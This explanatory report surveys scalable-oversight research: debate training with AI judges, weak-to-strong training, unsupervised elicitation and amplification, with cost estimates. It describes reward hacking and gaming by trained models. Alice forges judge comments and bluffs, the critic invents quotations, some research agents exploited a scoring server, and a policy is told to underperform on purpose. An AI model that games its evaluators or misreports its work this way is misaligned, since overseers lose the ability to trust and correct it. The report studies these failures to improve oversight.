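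The gains came mostly from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points with debate, while its rejection rate for correct ones barely changed. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the policy to produce more like it.

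Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Once a critic has given an input on which a program fails, the judge knows what to check without a rebuttal.

The condition about the critic comes from only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call it a well-supported hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal with added mathematics problems, instead gives the condition as a threshold of capability that the judge has to exceed. A developer could train a better critic if the critic's advantage determines whether debate helps, but that may not help if the judge is too weak to check anything.

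### From judging debates to training with them

A few groups have also trained the debaters. An Anthropic progress update from autumn 2023 described early work on training debaters with the short-story questions. Kenton and his co-authors later called the results promising, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites the update as work that did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy, and reports the first training that did.

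Both efforts trained debaters to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time. The training could therefore make the judge's verdicts more accurate, but it couldn't show whether debate makes a model answer questions better. Developers need to know that because users will see only the model's answer.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of debate in which Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises her solution. A frozen judge's eight votes determine how the reward is split, with r going to Alice and 1 − r to Bob.

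The split is meant to make tricks harder to sustain. Suppose Alice finds that calling a result "well known" wins her two more of the eight votes, raising her reward by 0.25. In plain RLAIF, training reinforces the trick without training an opponent to counter it. In debate, Bob's reward falls by 0.25, so training also reinforces any critique that wins those votes back. If Alice's answer is wrong, showing the error may be a good way to do that.

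The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used the known answers in training only for a comparison run of RLVR. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

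### How the policy fooled the judge

In the plain RLAIF runs, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random is right 70% of the time but has a coefficient of 0.

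Alice's methods were crude. She put fake comments from the judge or from Bob in her solutions, though Bob wasn't part of these runs. About 90% of her solutions had such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

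Two attempts to fix this without an opponent made things worse. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the format Anthropic used for constitutional AI's labels in 2022. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other attempt, the researchers made Alice write short numbered steps, and Alice's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

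With Bob in the game, Alice stopped impersonating anyone, but she still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. The judge worked through her solutions more carefully, and its coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

### The 45% and what it leaves out

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.63% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.74% | 4 |
| RLVR | 77.30% | 1 |

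With RLAIF as the floor and RLVR as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% is sensitive to small changes in these figures. The ceiling comes from a single RLVR run, and the PGR would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, or 57% if it had peaked one point lower. If the floor is instead the judge's own 66.7%, as in Burns and colleagues' formula, debate recovers 76% of the gap and plain RLAIF already recovers 56%.

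Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is truly higher than RLAIF's. They warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, even though all of them are likely to fail if the problem is hard.

They call the gain modest and care more about what happened after the peak. A developer who knows the correct answers can stop an RLAIF run at its peak of 72.6%. But developers would mainly use an AI judge on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. There they can see only the reward, which keeps rising as the answers get worse, so they may train well past the peak without noticing. Debate accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, so the exact stopping point mattered much less. Comparing peaks therefore gives RLAIF an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

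Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. She would have taken longer to discover tricks even if Bob had contributed nothing. But slower learning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak, and matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, without a collapse afterwards. A run of plain RLAIF at the slower rate would separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning more clearly.

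The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Plain RLAIF then went wrong faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting Alice answer it helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result on rebuttals. So a rebuttal may be worth the extra turn only when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which is the situation debate is meant for.

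In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and occasionally revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy ended up close to normal, with or without Bob. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. An instruction is much easier to train away than a habit learned earlier, and Alice wasn't trying to protect the behaviour from training.

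### How the critic fooled the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit on his critiques, he wrote much longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the work that Alice's accuracy collapsed. When Bob wins whatever Alice writes, a correct solution gets her little more reward than a wrong one, so she can learn little from it.

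The researchers solved this with a word limit. They tried 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to Bob's private reasoning, which the judge never saw. All three limits kept the game balanced and led to similar peaks.

Bob still didn't behave as the researchers had hoped. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He used bold type and capital letters and insisted that an error was catastrophic. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. His default instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely conceded by the end, and he behaved the same way when instructed to attack.

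Kenton and colleagues don't think Bob has to be honest. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Only Alice's first answer matters to them after training. A bluff does little damage if the judge sees through it. They worry more that the word limit may also prevent useful criticism. An error that depends on several earlier steps can be hard to explain to a weak judge in 150 words, so the judge may approve a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed.

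Another experiment suggests that the judge is part of the problem. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have stuck too closely to its first impression, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from. Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings also had judges that made poor use of critiques, so better judges may matter as much as better debaters.

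### Why other experiments from 2026 disagree

A concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B, an open model, had less encouraging results. The model solved competition mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate training raised accuracy more than training on the judge's scores alone, but the judge got worse and increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce everything in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

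Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the other team handicapped it by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, the policy still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions.

The length of the critiques is at least as good an explanation. A 768-token critique can run to nearly 600 words, about four times the longest limit at Google DeepMind, where critics without a limit ruined the training. On this reading, both teams saw the same tendency in the critic, and one found a way to contain it. The Qwen result also came from a single random seed and is presented as an illustration.

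Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because the policy learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one. The reward stops being useful only when that difference disappears or reverses.

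The other disagreement is about whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without updating any model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every combination. The group then imitated training by drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. The top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% when n = 1 to 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, when n = 10. The group could select critiques in the same way, keeping those that lowered the solution's score the most.

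On programming problems, stronger selection by an unaided judge led to higher scores and lower accuracy, as in the RLAIF runs. Adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference, so a critic that was only given instructions did about as well as an optimised one. If that holds in real training, a developer could get most of debate's benefit without training a second player. But in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, a frozen critic did no better than plain RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

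Selection may be too weak to show the benefit of training the critic, because it can only pick from solutions that a model already writes, one question at a time. Alice's impersonation of the judge worked on nearly every problem, and training could strengthen that habit across all of them at once. A fixed critic may handle ordinary mistakes but fail against a trick like that. Arcadia Alignment raises this limitation itself, and adds that its main results come from 28 questions, with debaters that couldn't reason privately and a judge that answered in a single token. The Google DeepMind evidence is also thin, since the paper gives it one sentence. Nobody has yet compared fixed and trained critics in full training runs on the same task.

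### What a developer could have known, and when

At the end of 2022, developers had a theory of debate and two experiments in which arguments didn't help people. Anthropic had meanwhile shown that AI feedback could train a less harmful assistant, so choosing AI feedback over debate was an easy decision on the evidence available. A year later, Michael and colleagues published a result they describe as the first demonstration that debate helps judges on a realistic task.

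By the end of 2024, debate had better results, but they didn't show whether developers should use it to train production models. Judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and debate helped judges who couldn't see the text. When the judge could see everything, Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage over the judge alone. Published training results covered reading questions on which debaters were assigned sides. Small and unreliable gains are therefore a plausible reason developers left debate out of the models of that period, although a company may also have had unpublished results.

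The evidence was stronger by late 2026. Published work reported that debate training had kept an AI judge useful over many steps on difficult problems, though it made training slower and more complicated. That result is a good reason to run a trial. It can't have influenced models that were already finished in August, and two months is little time to change how a company trains its main models, so the lack of documented use by October 2026 is almost no evidence of what developers thought of the result.

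None of these studies used debate to train a model on fuzzy tasks, where developers need it most. Kenton and colleagues propose doing so with a stronger AI judge, kept out of the training, in place of the answer key. They expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot when there is no objective answer. The researchers who set the word limits knew that long critiques were ruining the training, and that 150 words was safe, because they could check Alice's answers. A developer training a model to write research proposals would notice if a critic won every debate, but would struggle to tell whether a critic that won half of them was finding real faults.

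## Experiments on weak-to-strong training and amplification

The risk in weak-to-strong training is that the stronger model copies its supervisor's mistakes. Unlike debate, the method has no critic that could learn to fool a judge. Since 2023, several experiments have measured how much the stronger model copies these mistakes. The best results come from small models and public datasets, and results have been much weaker in settings close to production training. There are fewer experiments on amplification, and most date from before 2022.

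### OpenAI's results in 2023

Burns and colleagues paired small supervisor models with larger student models on three kinds of task. All were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
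| Chess puzzles, where the model names the best move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| ChatGPT reward modelling, where the model predicts which reply a labeller preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

The confidence loss changes what the student learns from. In plain training, the target for each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target becomes

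(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its view. At the start of training α is zero, because the student first has to learn from the labels what the task is. It then rises over the first fifth of training.

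The method raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The method relies on the student's confident predictions being mostly right, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also sets the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers in known proportions.

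Reward modelling, the task closest to production, had the poorest results. Intermediate models helped in chess but made no difference to reward modelling in early tests. Training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised the recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Even with both improvements, the recovery was only 30–40%.

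Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. Part of the answer may be that it was easy to get a large model to do the language tasks. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. ChatGPT labellers' preferences are probably harder to learn from text on the web.

At the end of 2023, the researchers who had proposed weak-to-strong training called their methods proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today".

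### Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the problem with a student of 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B-Base) and a supervisor of 0.5 billion (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat). The main task was again to pick the better of two chat replies, this time from public datasets. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand:

- training on all the weak labels;
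- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- letting the student label the data itself;
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best of these reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine research agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each had a vague starting direction, its own workspace, access to a shared forum, and a server that scored its predictions. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use.

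The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were also using the test set to select methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the correct label for a question by changing one answer and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the company detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but the figure is still the best of many attempts on one test set.

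Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, where the hand-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse on code.

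### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production infrastructure, corrects weak labels before the student learns from them:

1. The student, still untrained on the task, compares the two replies under several wordings and in both orders. The strength of its preference gives a starting probability that A is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's preference is stable.
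3. Bayes' rule combines the student's preference with the supervisor's label, and the student trains on the resulting probabilities.
4. The trained student replaces the untrained one, and the procedure runs again, twice in all.

Suppose the supervisor prefers A and is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one. If the student is 90% sure that B is better, the probability for A falls to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

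and the label switches to B. If the student leans towards B by only 55%, the probability for A is 0.66, and the supervisor's label stands.

On Anthropic's own comparisons of helpful replies, Claude's preferences were mostly too weak to override the supervisor, so the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers mention that letting Claude reason before it chooses, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the replies themselves, might draw out stronger preferences, but they tried neither.

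Anthropic's accounts differ on which method this was. The company's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim. The technical post calls it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identifies it as an expectation-maximisation method, named after the statistical technique that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating their reliability. The post gives the method a PGR of 0.78 on chat data, well below the record of 0.97. The technical post is probably right, because its diagnosis of weak preferences fits that method closely.

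If the technical post is right, the method that transferred best to mathematics and code has no reported trial on production data. Anthropic instead tried a method that depends heavily on the student's untrained judgments, as did the method that failed on code. The two may be the same method. The trial is weak evidence against weak-to-strong training in general, but better evidence that a high score on small models doesn't predict a gain in production, which is what a team deciding whether to adopt the method needs to know.

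### Training without a supervisor's labels

Related work at Anthropic removes the weak supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model label its own training data. They describe this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation in which the student ignores the supervisor.

The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

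α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can predict each label from all the others. In one of the paper's examples, the model labels two pairs of contradictory claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. Contradictory claims can't both be true, so the model has to choose one from each pair. Choosing "honesty" and "correct code" scores higher than choosing "honesty" and "cheating", because "honesty" and "correct code" both fit the model's existing concept of harmlessness and so predict each other better.

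The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, assigns the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start.

On open Llama models, this method did about as well as training on correct labels at spotting wrong mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It reached 68.0% accuracy at choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, compared with 65.5% for training on crowd workers' labels. It also reached about 80% at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do poorly, with human annotators reaching 60%.

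The method described in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, can draw out only what the model already has a clear idea of. When the researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. A company's particular wishes for its product could be just as hard to discover this way. The researchers therefore write that people still have to supply a task description or a constitution.

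Their test closest to production used 5,000 pairs of replies. Claude Sonnet 4's pretrained model labelled the pairs without human help, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4's reward model scored the two assistants the same on average, with the one trained without human labels ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code.

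The comparison of the reward models themselves was less favourable to the unsupervised method. On a standard benchmark, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, and it did much better on two hard sets of questions, where most of the others scored close to chance. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised reward model had been slightly ahead, so the stronger model gained more from good human labels, at least on these tests. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised reward models to do better than those trained on human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks.

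The assistants trained in an earlier version of the experiment were far from a finished product. One based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained for much longer on far more data, won 92% against the same counterpart.

All of this is research, though it used a production-scale model. A developer that can afford good human labels has little reason to switch to a method that matches them on average and does worse on code. The savings would matter more on subjects where good labels are scarce. With Claude Sonnet 4, the unsupervised reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs.

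Those are also the subjects where a failure is hardest to notice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this family, along with some that train on easy questions and hope for the best on hard ones. They changed the data in three ways that a developer might meet in practice:

- *A more conspicuous pattern.* Asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
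- *Few or no bad examples.* The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were malicious, and often did worse when almost none were.
- *Questions without a factual answer.* The methods were often as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. One ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

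No method handled all three reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training itself, and some of their datasets were artificial. Their main worry still applies to any method designed for tasks without correct labels. A developer can't measure the method's accuracy on the tasks where it is most useful, and could keep using a reward model that had learned the wrong concept. A team that trains on human labels can at least have experts check a sample of them.

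### A weaker Claude designs training for a stronger one

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that resembles weak-to-strong training of a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of its production alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

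The winning solution had just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that ratio refers to the number of examples, Anthropic's production alignment training uses around 30 million.

Sonnet 5 was weaker than the model it worked on, but it proposed data and methods, and benchmark scores showed which of them worked. The weak supervisor in the 2023 experiments instead judged individual answers, and its errors went straight into the labels. Anthropic also forbade Claude to distil its own alignment into the target model, which seems to rule out something close to the original form of weak supervision. Like Nvidia's use of a weaker model to generate data for Nemotron-4, the approach depends on good tests.

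An engineer can improve a chess program that easily beats them, as long as they can count its wins. If no benchmark measures a failure, Sonnet 5 has no score to improve, and the problem of a weak judge returns. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a released model would need.

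The result could still give developers less reason to adopt supervision methods that are harder to check, if a few thousand well-chosen examples and a set of benchmarks can bring a model close to production standard. But the experiment was not part of the released Opus 4.8's training, so for now it too counts as research.

### Amplification with books and teams of people

The best-known amplification-style experiment is OpenAI's *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Jeff Wu, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which were far too long for the model to read at once. The model summarised each section of a book, then summarised the combined summaries, and repeated this until a single summary remained.

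People taught the model each of these steps by writing examples and comparing its outputs. To judge a summary near the top of the tree, they could read the shorter summaries below it instead of the book. This let people supervise a task that would have taken each labeller many hours to check directly, which was the purpose of amplification and recursive reward modelling. The model produced sensible summaries of entire books, and a small minority matched the quality of human ones, but others read like lists of events. A detail in chapter 2 that seems trivial but explains the ending can be lost at the first step, and nobody judging summaries further up the tree would know it was missing.

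A fixed rule split the books, so the experiment didn't test whether people can break up a question that has no natural sections. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied that question under the name "factored cognition". It asked whether a group could solve a hard problem if each member worked briefly on one part and nobody saw the whole. In one set-up, programmers took turns working on a problem for a few minutes each and passed on only what they had written. These experiments didn't establish that such teams could match one capable person with enough time, and Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

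Decomposition by people likely lost ground for several reasons. Mai and colleagues write that it is hard to scale to complex tasks. Someone who doesn't understand a subject may not know which subquestions matter, and writing them takes time even for someone who does. Decomposition also became less necessary once models could take in a whole book, as Gemini 1.5 could in 2024, because developers no longer had to split the book up to get a summary. Labellers still couldn't read the book quickly, but a product team can more easily leave that problem unsolved.

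A system can also behave badly when each of its components works well. Mai and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. One component asks a person which restaurants they like, one finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and one books a table. Combined properly, they make one reservation. But if the agent books a table at every restaurant anybody mentions and only then looks for the overlap, it makes unwanted bookings, even though a person who checked the components separately would have approved all three.

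### Is reasoning training amplification?

Amplification may have reached production under another name. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which resembles amplification. By reasoning at length, the model finds better answers than it could give immediately. Training makes it better at finding them, and the next round starts with the improved model. A long chain of reasoning also often splits a problem into parts, as amplification does. Mai and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, an early openly documented reasoning model, learned to plan, reflect and correct itself from a reward for its solutions.

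| | Iterated amplification | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the problem | A person | The model |
| Who combines the parts | A person | The model |
| What decides that an answer is good | The person's way of splitting and combining | A program that checks the answer, or a judge's score |
| What the model learns | To give the team's answer directly | To reason in ways that earn reward |

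The objection is that nothing in the second column amplifies a person's judgment. In amplification, the assistants help a person reach the conclusion that person would have reached alone with far more time, which is supposed to make the answer trustworthy even if nobody can check it. A reasoning model instead uses its extra time to meet whatever standard the reward sets.

The difference hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because the right answer is the same no matter who solves it. It matters a great deal for a question like the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, about the largest risks in a hundred-page design. A person splitting up that question would decide which risks to ask about, while a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts would learn to cover the risks the judge rewards. More reasoning could make the model's report more thorough, or only more convincing to that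 judge.

Reasoning training is closer to constitutional AI than to amplification, because no person works through the question. Human judgment arguably still plays a part, since the model learned to reason from human writing and a developer can give the judge written principles. The comparison with amplification is fair when explaining how models become more capable, but misleading about how people supervise them. It also suggests that developers had little commercial reason to return to amplification, because they could get the benefit of splitting problems into parts without paying people to split them.

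Mai and colleagues propose putting supervision back into this kind of training. A reasoning model would split a task into parts simple enough for an AI of roughly human ability, which people keep aligned with their values through methods such as RLHF. That AI would solve and judge the parts, the reasoning model would combine them, and a program would check the complete solution. The reward would add the result of this check to the scores for the parts. The proposal still needs tasks with checkable answers. It also assumes that good parts usually make a good whole, but the restaurant example shows that they may not. They offer the proposal as a roadmap and report no experiments.

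## What it would cost to add these methods to a training pipeline

Amplification takes a lot of human time. Debate can run without people, as it did at Google DeepMind, but the developer has to pay for extra computing and keep the two players balanced. Kenton and colleagues describe these requirements but don't price them, so any cost estimate rests partly on assumptions.

### Computation

The debate runs used a quarter of RLAIF's learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, and spent only about half of each batch on Alice's solutions. If progress were proportional to both, debate would need 4 × 2 = 8 times as many steps as RLAIF. The true factor may be well below eight, because halving the number of solutions makes each step noisier but doesn't halve its size, and a team with more practice might not need such a low learning rate.

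The cost of each step depends on how much text the models write. For every problem, the training procedure works like this:

1. It picks one turn at random to train, such as Alice's solution or Bob's critique.
2. The model writes any earlier turns once.
3. It writes several versions of the chosen turn. Each version continues to the end of the debate and gets its own verdict from the judge.
4. Only the versions of the chosen turn update the model.

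Suppose the model writes eight versions, and that a solution takes 10,000 tokens and a critique or rebuttal takes 5,000. Nearly all of these tokens are private reasoning, because the visible part can be at most 150 words. Each of the judge's eight votes takes 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words), the length of the judge's replies early in the RLAIF runs. The other token counts are guesses.

Each problem used to train the critique then requires one solution, eight critiques and eight votes on each critique, for a total of 10,000 + 8 × (5,000 + 32,000) = 306,000 tokens.

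| Tokens written | RLAIF | Debate, one critique | Debate with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem that trains the solution | 336,000 | 376,000 | 416,000 |
| Problem that trains the critique | – | 306,000 | 346,000 |
| Problem that trains the rebuttal | – | – | 311,000 |
| Average per problem | 336,000 | 341,000 | 358,000 |
| Solutions trained per problem, on average | 8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Tokens per trained solution | 42,000 | 85,000 | 134,000 |

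Debate adds only 1% to the text generated for the average problem, or 6% with a rebuttal, because the judge's votes make up most of the text in every version. The larger increase is per trained solution. Debate trains the solution on fewer problems, so each trained solution takes about twice as much text with one critique and three times as much with a rebuttal. These ratios barely change if the judge's tokens take a quarter as much compute as the policy's, as they might if the judge were a smaller model.

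Debate adds proportionally less compute on long tasks. If Alice's turn is an agent run of a million tokens and the other lengths stay the same, debate with one critique generates only 16% more tokens per trained solution than RLAIF. Training the critic adds little because eight critiques share one long run. But a critic would probably need far more than the 5,000 tokens assumed here to check such a long run, and the count leaves out the compute needed to read it.

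RLAIF also uses fewer tokens as its judge stops checking the work. On these assumptions, the tokens needed per trained solution fell from 42,000 to about 15,000 when the judge's replies shrank to 500 words. Some of the tokens a developer saves by avoiding debate are therefore tokens the judge would need to keep checking the work.

Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both players, so learning to criticise may have interfered with learning to solve problems. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed.

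An eightfold increase in computing would be very expensive for a whole reinforcement learning run. A developer could limit the increase by using debate only on fuzzy tasks. If those tasks took up 5% of the run's computing without debate and needed eight times as much with it, the whole run would need 35% more computing.

This saving carries a risk if plain RLAIF still covers other tasks. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the problems. The policy trained on correct answers did much worse on problems it hadn't seen, while the one trained on the judge's scores lost less of its ability to persuade the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy that learns to exploit the judge on a few badly judged tasks could therefore do the same on many others.

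### Engineering

Kenton and colleagues write that debate complicates the code and makes reinforcement learning harder in general. Some of the extra work only has to be done once, such as building software that can run a debate, branch it at any turn and send rewards to the right player.

Developers may have to rebalance the game repeatedly. The researchers found that critiques needed a word limit, and they also tried allowing draws, which did no better than plain RLAIF. Each failed variant uses up a training run. A new judge or a more capable policy could upset the balance again, and a developer working on fuzzy tasks would have no answer key to reveal the problem.

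Shah has described a version of debate that would be easier to add to a training pipeline. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, quotes Shah's informal account in a post. The model writes two answers to a request, and two AI debaters each defend one of them. A judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards that debater. The developer can also use the winning and losing answers as a preference pair to train the model on the original task.

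A developer wouldn't necessarily have to rebuild its main training system to try debate. If debates produced the preference labels, the main pipeline would still receive preference pairs, as it does when people or an AI judge compare answers, so the team that runs it would only have to change the source of one dataset. Another team could train the debaters separately, but someone would still have to stop them from exploiting the judge, and the labels can go out of date as the policy changes.

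### Human time

A developer could also spend the money on better human labels. In the 2024 discussion of Gemini 1.5, a commenter replying to Wei Dai worked out a budget of $2 million for 1,000 labels, or $2,000 each, which would pay for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Each label would cost about 3,000 times the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues estimated for an ordinary human label, but $2 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

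Time need not be an obstacle either. If each label took one skilled employee five days, 100 employees would finish 1,000 labels in 50 working days.

The same reply suggested combining these expert labels with several hundred thousand cheap ones. One part of the reward model learns to predict the cheap label, and another learns how far the expert label differs from it. If confident but wrong answers get 0.8 from the cheap labels and 0.3 from experts, the second part learns a correction of −0.5 for them. This method targets the consistent mistakes that debate is also meant to catch, but it doesn't need a second player.

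Whether careful labels are the better buy depends mainly on three numbers:

- *How many labels the reward model needs.* The figure of 1,000 was a guess about a model that has already had plenty of RLHF on short texts. Its author was surprised at how little research there was on the question.
- *How long each label takes.* An engineer who reads a million-token run in full needs about 50 hours. At the same hourly rate, that is $10,000 per label, and $2 million buys only 200 of them.
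- *How often the labels need replacing.* If the policy learns to exploit the reward model, the developer has to collect more.

Suppose a debate pipeline costs $5 million to build and run. Two rounds of careful labels cost $4 million and three cost $6 million, so debate becomes cheaper at the third round, provided it works as well as the labels do. Debate becomes cheaper sooner if each new subject needs its own experts. If the experts can't tell good work from bad even in ten hours, more labels won't help.

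Debate would probably take a lot of human feedback too, according to Michael (2024) in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, because models weren't very good at debating or judging. Michael, the first author of the experiments with New York University's debaters, expected debate to need "the kind of investment that the RLHF pipelines have at this point" to get a competitive result, and he thought well-resourced organisations were best placed to make it.

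Michael expected this but gave no figures. The Google DeepMind experiment has since worked without human judges, at least in mathematics. Michael may still be right about fuzzy tasks, where a judge's taste matters more.

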